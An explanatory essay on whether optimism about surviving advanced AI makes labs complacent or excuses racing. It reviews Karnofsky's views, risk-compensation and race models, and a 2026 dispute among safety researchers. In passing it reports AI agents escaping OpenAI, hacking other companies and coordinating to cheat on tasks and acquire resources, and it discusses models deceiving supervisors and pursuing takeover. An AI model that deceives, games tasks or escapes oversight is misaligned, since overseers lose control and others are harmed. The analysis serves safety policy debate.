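# Does optimism about surviving advanced AI make developers complacent and excuse racing?

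## What the optimists claimed and what they are accused of

Many people who study artificial intelligence think it could endanger humanity. Their central worry is alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If developers fail at this with systems far more capable than people, the misaligned systems could gain lasting control over humanity, an outcome the field calls AI takeover. The companies most likely to build such systems first are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

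People who take the danger of AI takeover seriously disagree about how hard it is to avoid. In March 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an essay arguing that humanity might avoid takeover through ordinary effort and luck, even while handling the problem badly. He called this "success without dignity". He restated the view in July 2025 in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he worked at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Critics reply that such optimism makes developers complacent and gives safety-minded companies an excuse to race to build the technology they warn about.

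### Moderates and pessimists

The moderates think AI takeover is a serious risk but that ordinary effort has a fair chance of preventing it. Many of them have worked at or around Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or at Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems even if they aim to take over. They count as optimists only by comparison. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that when he joined the foundation's team on such questions in 2019, a short summary of its hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

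The pessimists think takeover is very likely unless the world stops developing superhuman AI. They are most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their best-known statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. A year after it came out, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) were giving away copies and asking for as much help as possible, in a retrospective also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

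The camps also differ about how change happens. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog described Open Philanthropy's approach and credited most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. His examples include export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and the labs' own safety policies. On this account, public argument may be necessary but is a small part of the job. The pessimists put much more weight on saying loudly that the situation is desperate. The two sides also disagree about what the moderates used to believe. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked readers to try to refute his account of those beliefs, since he had been giving critiques in private that nobody had checked.

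### The 2023 essay

Karnofsky's title plays on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", the idea that humanity is probably doomed but should at least put up a good fight. Dignity here means how well people handle the problem, and Karnofsky wanted to know what happens if they handle it poorly. He defined "minimal dignity" as a scenario in which the communities and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI grow essentially no further, in size or influence, than they had by early 2023, and produce no highly surprising research or insights.

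That assumption still allows for a good deal of work. Karnofsky thought it plausible that AI companies would have commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to spend heavily on making their models behave. He pictured them attacking their own models to find faults and training those away, or using AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, with people checking a sample of the arguments. He also hoped developers might learn to train a model on its own internal states, for instance to penalise dishonesty. His scenario did not include a great awakening by society or the safety field.

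In that world, Karnofsky gave humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover, which a footnote defines as more than 10%. Even someone who put the chance of takeover under minimal dignity at 85% could agree. He also thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists, because takeover is a fairly specific event and they were close to certain of it. This argument has some force against near-certainty but little against ordinary pessimism, because people staying in charge of machines more capable than themselves is also a fairly specific event.

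Karnofsky divided the path to surviving advanced AI into two stages. The first, which he called the initial alignment problem, is to develop AI systems that are very powerful, roughly at human level, and safe. He thought danger was likely by default but not certain. Developers train a model on vast amounts of human text and then reinforce the behaviour they approve of, and several factors affect whether the result is safe. If the model can earn approval by deceiving its supervisors, training will teach it to deceive. Even with accurate feedback, it might learn "do whatever gets rewarded" instead of "do what the supervisor hopes for". The risk also depends on whether people review each step of a long task or only the result. And nobody knew whether capable systems tend to form ambitious goals of their own. The leading models of early 2023 had been trained on vast amounts of text with very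 little reinforcement, which Karnofsky considered good news, though he guessed the balance would become less favourable.

Karnofsky called the next difficulty the deployment problem. One developer's safe system does not stop another developer from building something stronger and less safe, and building gets cheaper every year. Karnofsky hoped that the safe systems would do much to solve this problem. They might discover a cheap method of alignment that keeps working as AI grows more capable. They might help produce a demonstration of danger so convincing that governments impose standards and monitoring. Or they might help in some other way, such as by finding and patching security holes fast enough to contain even very capable AI. Any of these could make misaligned systems rare and leave enough aligned systems to help keep them rare.

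Karnofsky listed three common objections. AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Human-level ability might come with ambitious, misaligned aims. Or a few rogue systems might cause catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He called each objection plausible and rated each at under 50%. Even so, the plan could be more likely to fail than to succeed. If each objection had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, and any one were enough to make the plan fail, the chance that none was true would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

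He wrote that success would look ugly, because most successful human ventures resemble "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples were the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the price of solar power and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. Flawed safeguards may still work, just as a bednet full of holes may still keep someone from getting malaria.

Karnofsky also wrote near the top of the essay that it is "not meant to make anyone relax", and he gave a reason. He and the pessimists both picture the chance of success as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. On such a curve, if p is the chance of success, a little extra effort raises it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). That product is about 0.01 when p is 1%, 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.25 when p is 50%. So a reader whom Karnofsky persuades to move from 1% to 10% has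 reason to work harder, because the same effort now raises the chance of success about nine times as much. But effort loses its value again as p approaches 100%, so the warning works only for readers who take in the number he actually gave.

Which work seems most useful also depends on the odds of survival. Karnofsky wrote that people who believe only a miracle can save them tend to care about buying time and finding brilliant minds. He thought many duller things would also help, such as security, standards, monitoring and good relations with regulators. He suspected that people counting on a miracle had a self-serving preference for intellectual work over public relations.

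### The 2025 restatement

Two years later Karnofsky had become gloomier about society and more hopeful about the technology. When 80,000 Hours asked how far the world was from a rational response to AI, he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how well humanity is handling it, and put the score at "probably pretty close to a 0". The podcast's producers summarise his odds of things going well, if people remain reckless, as roughly 50/50. His own words in the interview lean a little further: "probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". He also said, however, that he did not know whether a happy ending was the easier story to tell overall. Even odds or somewhat better is a fair reading, and it is a long way up from "more than 10%". (The figures are not strictly comparable. The 2023 one is a lower bound and concerns takeover alone.)

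His reasons for losing faith in society were political. In 2023 the pioneering AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI, the heads of the top AI companies signed a letter about extinction, and Britain held an international summit. Later, regulation he considered moderate met with hostility, and there was an attempt in the United States to bar the states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to take their place. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler, he saw few consequences for the company. About six months before the interview, he had circulated a private document whose title, "Less Dignity, More Hope", sums up the change in his views.

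Karnofsky's hope came from two technical developments. First, he thought AI was moving through the range of human intelligence more slowly than older popular accounts had implied. Those accounts placed the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein so close together on a scale of intelligence that machines would pass all three almost at once. By his reckoning, AI passed the village idiot around 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4, and researchers had since had two and a half years with systems clever enough to be worth studying but not clever enough to escape detection every time. Second, companies had got surprisingly far by training AI on short tasks with checkable answers, mostly in coding. He had expected them to give AI open-ended assignments, such as making money by any means, and to reward the results, which would teach it to accumulate power. He thought an AI trained on short tasks might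 cheat on its work without developing any wish to run the world.

This last thought rests on a distinction that Karnofsky accused the pessimists of blurring, between a misaligned system, which does things its developers did not want, and one that is also power-seeking, which tries to gain control. People are misaligned with one another all the time, but most still do useful work and follow the rules, partly because they could not take over if they tried. He expected roughly human-level AI to be similar, given modest precautions. Even a few months of such AI could then supply thousands or millions of person-years of labour on alignment, measuring the risks, ways to enforce agreements between rivals who do not trust each other, and tools for catching dangerous AI in the wild.

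Events have since weakened part of the case. In July 2025 Karnofsky could say that nobody had seen AI models, when let loose in an environment, try to get money for themselves or set up copies that people could not shut down. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how, the next summer, agents broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies, and whole groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. That looks more like power-seeking than anything Karnofsky had to explain away in 2025. It also fits his other point, because people did find out, though late and gradually. But the period in which people can both learn from AI misbehaviour and catch it may be short. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers whose conversations Karnofsky drew on most for the 2023 essay, had warned on a podcast that superintelligent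 AI researchers might arrive within a year.

### Four statements that sound alike

Arguments about "success without dignity" tend to slide between four statements:

- AI could go well even if people make little effort.
- AI will go well.
- Making little effort is acceptable.
- Therefore a lab that worries about the danger may build frontier models.

In his 2023 essay, Karnofsky argues only that AI could go well with little effort. He wrote that year that his point was "nothing like" a promise that everything would be fine, and in 2025 he said that humanity might handle AI very well and die anyway. Still, he had moved from "could" to "probably" by then, and a listener who remembers only the gist may think he said "will".

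He firmly rejects the idea that little effort is acceptable. He told 80,000 Hours that people were taking far more risk with AI than in any other area and far more than they should. If everyone shared his views, he said, the world would probably pause AI development and demand a strong safety case before continuing. This is consistent with optimism, because a risk can be too high to accept even when disaster is unlikely.

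His position on building is less clear. He thinks a safety-focused company may build frontier models, and he wants Anthropic to stay competitive. In 2023 he wrote in a footnote to his essay that working for an AI lab, and so speeding up AI, might make matters worse and might still be right. He argues that too many rivals will race whatever the worried people do, and that a company at the frontier can reduce the danger in ways that outsiders cannot. He does not base his case for building on the chance of getting lucky.

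The belief that alignment may be manageable cannot justify building advanced AI by itself, but Karnofsky's justification would be much weaker without it. If modest safety measures did not reduce risk at all, as some pessimists think, a careful lab would have little to offer that a careless one did not. The same blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), observed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while things look grim for everyone to someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that.

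### The two charges

The complacency charge is that saying ordinary effort might suffice makes people try less hard. Karnofsky's disclaimers do not answer it, because his audience can adopt the idea that little effort is acceptable even if he rejects it. The relevant audience includes engineers deciding how long to test a model, executives setting budgets and officials wondering whether to regulate. Karnofsky takes a similar risk seriously in alignment research. He told 80,000 Hours that even good research might give people a false sense of security and lead them to move on to other things. To support the charge, critics need to show that people hear the hopeful message, believe it, and then do less than they would have done after hearing a bleaker message or none.

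The racing charge is that the same message gives safety-focused labs a justification for building frontier models. Anthropic is the usual target. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, complained in a Bloomberg column that the company clings to its safety mission while building ever more powerful agents. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, inferred from Anthropic's conduct that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on what comes after. CA23 also credits the company with, among other things, probably improving some of its competitors' safety practices. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the wider movement many moderates come from has grown too close to the AI companies. All three object mainly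 to what a company or a movement does. To extend the charge to optimism, a critic has to show that without the hopeful message, people at the labs would have found it harder to recruit, raise money or justify their work to themselves.

Either charge could be true without the other. Suppose officials hear that muddling through may work and shelve a safety law, but every lab builds what it would have built anyway. Optimism has then made the officials complacent without excusing any racing. It could also excuse racing at a lab where nobody is complacent, if the staff work themselves to exhaustion on safety but can bring themselves to build frontier models only because they believe the safety work has a fair chance of succeeding.

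## When believing the danger is smaller reduces effort

According to the complacency charge, someone with a say in how carefully a lab builds AI hears the hopeful message, comes to think the danger is smaller, takes fewer precautions, and so makes a disaster more likely. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks or fewer precautions because they believe the danger is smaller. The classic example is driving. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, as *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts.

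An optimistic message can reduce effort only if it reaches people who set precautions, since a researcher with no say over release dates cannot cut a test short. It also has to lower their estimate of the danger, which it can do only if the estimate was high to begin with. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many players in AI do not believe in the risks, and that some may not care about them. Such people have little fear for optimism to reduce, and his roughly even odds would alarm them if they took those odds seriously.

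Fear of an AI takeover must also have been motivating a company's precautions. The company may test its models because customers, courts or regulators expect it to, and it would still have those reasons if it came to think a takeover was less likely. For the loss to matter, the precautions it drops must have been effective. If today's safety work would do almost nothing against superhuman AI, as the strictest pessimists believe, a lab that slackens loses almost no protection. Pessimists can still object that optimism weakens support for halting development, the precaution they do expect to work.

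### A developer with the wrong number

A small model makes the charge more exact. Suppose a developer chooses how much effort s to put into safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to remove the danger entirely). It believes that disaster has probability b if it makes no effort. A disaster would cost it L, and k sets how steeply the cost of effort climbs. The developer wants to make its expected loss plus the cost of its effort as small as possible:

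bL(1 − s) + ks²/2

At the margin, extra effort saves bL in expected losses and costs ks. The developer stops where the two are equal, at s = bL/k. If L/k = 1, its effort equals the risk it believes in. The remaining danger is the true risk multiplied by 1 − s.

| True risk | Believed risk | Effort | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
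| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The critics have the second row in mind, where the true risk is 0.8 but somebody persuades the developer that it is 0.4. As a result, the remaining danger triples from 0.16 to 0.48.

The third row applies if the optimists are right. The underlying danger is half as large as in the first row, but a disaster is more likely (0.24 against 0.16) because the developer sensibly puts in less effort. The developer is still better off, because with L and k both equal to 1, its expected loss and the cost of its effort add up to 0.32, compared with 0.48 in the first row. It is hard to call the reduced effort complacency if L covers everything at stake.

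L usually excludes some of the harm, because a company that causes a catastrophe bears only part of it. Suppose the total loss, including the developer's, is twice the developer's own. If the true risk is 0.4, the best effort for society is 0.8, but a developer that knows the true risk makes only half that effort. Liability or regulation might close this gap, but better information will not.

In the last row, the developer believes the risk is twice its true size and leaves the least danger. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants estimates to be both honest and useful.

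### Where effort counts most

In this model, more fear always means more effort, because each unit of effort removes the same share of the danger however bad things are. Karnofsky's reply to the complacency charge instead assumes an S-shaped curve, on which effort helps most when the odds are middling. On the standard logistic curve, one unit of effort raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points near the bottom (from 1.8% to 4.7%), 23 in the middle (from 50% to 73%), and 1 near the top (from 98.2% to 99.3%).

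In both models, further good news weakens the case for effort among people who already think survival more likely than not. The models differ on people who think the cause is nearly lost, because the first leaves out beliefs about how much good effort can do. Let t be the share of the danger that full effort could remove, so that the developer's best choice becomes s = tbL/k. A fatalist who puts the risk at 0.8 and t at 0.1 makes an effort of 0.08. Suppose Karnofsky persuades this person that the risk is only 0.4 but that full effort could remove all of it. Effort rises fivefold to 0.4, although the believed risk has halved.

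The effect of the optimistic message depends on what the listener believed before. It should motivate someone who thought all was lost, but it may relax someone who was already worried and working. It should make little difference to someone whose estimate of the chance of success rises from 30% to 70% on the logistic curve. That person has as much reason as before to make a small extra effort, because the curve is equally steep at both points. "Probably fine even if we are reckless" is bad news to a minister or investor who had assumed there was no danger of takeover.

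Karnofsky's reply therefore works well where despair is the problem, as it may be among pessimists. It is a weaker defense against the charge of complacency among lab staff and officials who were already moderately worried, where the charge matters most. It also assumes that people work in proportion to the good they expect to do. Some people work hardest when they are desperate, and only experiments on hopeful and alarming messages can show how common that is. Nobody has measured the curve itself, which is assumed for convenience.

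### When the technology really does become safer

*Notes on risk compensation* uses a model to show how good news can do harm even when it is true. In the model, a lab chooses how capable a system to build, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The outcome is worth C + a to the lab if everyone survives, where a is the value it puts on life without AI, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab does best by choosing C = S − a, or by building nothing if S is smaller than a.

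Let a = 1. When safety S is 1 or less, the lab builds nothing and everyone survives. When S is 2, it builds a system with capability C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. The chance falls to 47% at S = 4 and 41% at S = 10, because each improvement in safety leads the lab to build something so much more capable that the danger grows. Aviation is a real example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

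Flying later became both common and safe. The model can produce the same result if capability stops being useful beyond some level. Suppose the lab gains nothing by going beyond C = 3. It reaches that limit at S = 4, and more safety no longer leads it to add capability. Safety work backfires only before that point, while the lab is still holding back on capability. After it, survival rises from 47% to 74% at S = 10 and 90% at S = 30.

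In the same model, suppose S is 2 but the lab mistakenly believes things are as safe as if S were 4. It then builds a system with C = 3 instead of stopping at 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. This is the clearest case of the complacency charge, because only the lab's belief has changed.

One commenter on the post doubted that the condition held for AI, because safety worries were not holding labs back much. The post's author mostly agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance that this would change. If the commenter is right, labs have little restraint for optimism to loosen, so it cannot do much harm that way. Optimism could still reduce the resources that go into safety. The model leaves out this effect because it assumes that outsiders do all the safety work.

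### Races between developers

When a developer has rivals, taking a precaution may make it lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

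Suppose n teams are racing, their capabilities range from 0 to µ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level s, and e measures the enmity between teams. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth se to it. But the cut also makes its AI more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each settle on s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the danger disappears. If they stay at full enmity and each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

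Each team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are and takes them because working safely would make it lose the race, so none of the teams is complacent. The result also depends on there being a single prize and on teams choosing once, without being able to watch each other or make a deal.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider teams that misjudge the danger, but their reasoning extends to such teams. Suppose every team believes that shortcuts carry only a fraction q of their true danger. The equilibrium level of safety then becomes s = µ/(en) − (1 − q)/q. For two teams with µ and e equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50% even when both judge the danger correctly. If both underestimate it by a fifth (q = 0.8), safety falls to 0.25 and the true chance of disaster rises to 75%.

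In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states competing over a risky military technology to see what happens to the race when the technology becomes safer. In each period, a state may learn more about the technology. It then deploys the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. A disaster hurts both sides and is worse than losing. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger, so states have a reason to wait.

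In one of their numerical examples, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states hold off at first, and if the trailing state catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but a disaster more likely overall. If both states wrongly believed the risk had fallen to 16%, the harm would be even greater, because they would deploy just as eagerly without the extra safety.

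As in the one-lab model, this result depends on there already being some restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of a safety improvement when the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Stafford and colleagues prove the reversal for evenly matched states, provided that the weaker version is safe and effective enough to be a real alternative, which means very safe and moderately effective. If enmity is so high that both sides deploy everything anyway, better safety simply reduces the danger.

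Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model by Trager and others, reaches the more modest conclusion that competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that an increase in danger requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. That conclusion seems the better guide to AI. The formal reversal shows that good news can do harm, but not how often it does.

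### Newer models of the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Once either firm's technology passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

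The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes beyond the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is. In between, either pattern can last, and which one does depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race at a hazard of 0.4, and all-out racing is ruled out at 1.1.

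Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the hazard. If the firms acted on a belief about it instead, a message that the danger is smaller than they think could tip the whole industry from restraint into racing. In the same model, news that alignment research is going well pushes towards restraint, because faster safety progress means that a firm keeping pace with safety gives up less growth. For example, suppose the hazard once capabilities outrun safety stays at 0.4, while safety research speeds up from 0.5 to 0.75. The cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and restraint becomes possible. Karnofsky's view contains some of both kinds of optimism.

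Labs may now have more restraint to lose than they did a few years ago. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. Their support doesn't mean the labs will slow down, but if they do, they could start racing again after good news about the danger. Pacing is also harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

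Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found a similar pattern in a different way in *AI Safety and Competition*. In their model, two firms each choose between releasing a technology early, which gives the first mover a larger market share, and testing it first. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, competition can push both firms to release too soon. When the chance is higher, each may prefer to let the other release first, and when it is high enough, neither releases early. The model assumes that firms can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, which is much more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for an AI takeover.

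Whether careful people's optimism matters may depend on who else is racing. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none of them may survive. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable. If AI is like this, Karnofsky could reassure every cautious developer without changing the outcome, as long as none became more reckless than the most reckless player. But recklessness in Polborn's model comes from how much a player values winning, so applying it to beliefs about danger is an extrapolation.

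These models differ even on whether more rivals make a race worse. Polborn found that additional players reduce recklessness. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found the opposite in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, they go ahead despite understanding the danger.

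Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race among three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to each lab bearing only part of the danger its speed creates. If full speed carries a 25% risk, the contest's share drops to 44%. The inputs come from a forecasters' scenario, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

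The labs in Gan's model also know the risk, but their safety effort is fixed, so they can respond to danger only by changing speed. When Gan instead makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. On these numbers, a message that made labs slightly less diligent would do less damage than one that undermined support for a common speed limit. A single lab that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only partway.

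All these models assume that developers respond sensibly to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind.

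This weakens the link between believing in less danger and taking fewer precautions, at least during a race, but does not eliminate it. Both risk levels compared were high, and behaviour seemed to differ more when the maximum risk was only 10%. The risk fell on the individual player, whereas an AI takeover would affect everyone. Participants also learned the odds from the rules, while a developer has to decide whose estimate to believe.

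## Accuracy: whether an estimate should be judged by its effects

Moderates accused of breeding complacency have a simple first reply: they say that ordinary effort may be enough because they believe it. As an argument, it runs:

- The estimate is our best reading of the evidence.
- People should report their best reading of the evidence.
- So if the estimate has harmful effects, that is no reason to report a gloomier one.

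If the first premise holds, the estimate is sincere but not necessarily correct. Forecasters can weigh the evidence honestly and still be badly wrong, especially about an event that has never happened.

Another complication is that people may respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. Take the earlier model in which a developer's effort equals the risk it believes in, and suppose the probability of disaster is 0.8 if nobody makes an effort. A forecaster announces a probability p of disaster after the developer responds, and the developer sets its effort at p. The chance of disaster is then 0.8(1 − p), so the forecast is accurate only if p = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A forecaster who announced 0.7 would prompt enough effort to cut the risk to 0.24, and would seem alarmist as a result.

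A conditional estimate avoids this problem. "80% if nobody makes an effort" stays true whatever people do when they hear it. Karnofsky's 2023 estimate was also conditional, since it assumed that the safety field would grow essentially no further. If complacent listeners do less than such an estimate assumes, it remains true but no longer applies to their situation.

The second premise has to require more than not lying, because a critic may only be asking moderates to keep quiet. The best reason for them to speak up is that selective silence distorts what everyone else hears. Suppose five researchers put the risk of takeover at 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Their average is 40%, but if the three most hopeful say nothing, the average the public hears is 75%.

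Exaggerating the risk does similar harm. Once listeners suspect that speakers double their numbers, they will halve whatever they hear, and a researcher who sincerely believes in a risk of 80% can no longer convey that belief. Exaggeration seems to help in the earlier model, where a developer that overestimated the risk left the least danger, but it works only until the developer finds out that the risk was exaggerated.

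An estimate should be judged by its accuracy, but its likely effects can be a reason to check it again or to take more care in stating it.

### False, misleading or better left unsaid

Critics of a hopeful estimate may object that it is false, that it is true but misleading, or that it is true but moderates should keep it to themselves. The reply that an estimate should be judged by its accuracy rather than its effects answers only the last objection.

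The speaker's honesty is not enough if the estimate is false or misleading. If it is false, the argument has to return to the evidence about alignment. But even a true statement can mislead, as when a surgeon tells a patient that most people do well after an operation that kills one in three. "We'll probably be fine even if we're reckless" may also mislead a listener who does not know that "probably" means little better than even odds.

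Few critics openly ask moderates to hide a true estimate. In the most prominent recent dispute on the subject, critics instead complained that moderates were hiding how worried they were.

### The April 2026 exchange

The quarrel began on the social network X, when someone asked what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many moderates come from it.) Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, answered that they were too calculating about what they said. He said Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" thought worried people should play down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, and build up influence for later. He argued that society can make sense of people who blurt out their opinions or have simple aims such as making money, but struggles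 when many of its specialists shade the truth for complicated reasons. He also made a separate argument that they put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue, and cited the accused's public statements. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and had said he wished the world had another five to ten years. In January 2026 he had published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as an attempt to "jolt people awake". Alexander wrote that these people did not believe every strategy except a pause was hopeless, which was why they had not said so. He thought some of their careful phrasing was meant for readers MIRI had put off.

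Alexander's quotations are good evidence against the claim that these people hide their fears, but weaker evidence against the claim that they play them down, which depends on how often and how prominently they express those fears.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought both men were confused about who believed what. He said that much of Bensinger's description, such as the refusal to speculate about dangers that nobody can yet observe, fit Anthropic's leaders reasonably well but not the researchers who had worked on misalignment at Open Philanthropy. He had never felt pressure from those researchers to play down his concerns. He also did not think Anthropic's leaders were coordinating with other worried people to sound calm, since they did not see themselves as part of such a group. He thought both groups had been reasonably honest. He believed that Amodei sincerely put the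 risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, a view Shlegeris considered very bad, and that most of the Open Philanthropy researchers put it higher.

If Shlegeris is right, Amodei is sincere in his calm about takeover, and critics should object that his estimate is wrong. Alexander's best quotation is also somewhat weaker evidence. A future that goes "really, really badly" could include a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague, so a person can put the probability of such a future at 25% and the probability of takeover below 5%. Alexander largely agreed with Shlegeris on this point. He accepted that Amodei did not find takeover very plausible, but thought Amodei saw a pretty high risk of something like permanent dictatorship.

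Both men withdrew part of what they had said. Bensinger apologised for seeming to criticise everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and agreed that many of them had very reasonable views. He called his phrase about Amodei and the "cluster" sloppy because it mixed the present views of a few leaders with habits he saw across the wider movement. He did not withdraw his criticism of those habits or of Anthropic. Alexander had accused MIRI of trying to sabotage other people's strategies. He took back the claim that MIRI had a communications strategy of undermining effective altruists, and said he had mistaken several staff members' posts for an official line.

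Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, partly defended Bensinger. He agreed that the description was something of a straw man, but thought it reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leadership. His best guess was that the same was true of the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said Shlegeris was defending people who had mostly left the foundation and no longer set its direction. Habryka recalled similar attitudes from the foundation's earlier years but did not produce the quotations.

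Habryka also alleged that Coefficient Giving had used its grants to punish people who would not be strategic in the way its main donor wanted. Shlegeris rejected that as a summary of the foundation's actions, though he thought it had been wrong to stop funding Habryka's organisation. If the allegation is true, it is more serious than any complaint about tone, because people who fear for their funding may keep quiet without being asked.

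The dispute may be irrelevant to most officials. A commenter who briefs European policymakers on AI estimated that about 88% of those he met had never discussed the danger, and that only about 2% had heard enough to form an opinion.

### What a critic can ask of a moderate

A critic who asks moderates to say plainly what they believe cannot also demand that they sound more frightened than they are. Bensinger mostly respects this limit. He wrote that he had never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that his criticisms were compatible with the company having a chance of solving alignment.

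His own sample of an adequate message, in which a company announces that its technology has "a high chance of killing us all or otherwise devastating the world", is harder to reconcile with it. A chief executive who puts the chance of takeover below 5% and of disaster of any kind at 25% could sincerely say that the technology has a high chance of devastating the world, but probably not that it has a high chance of killing us all.

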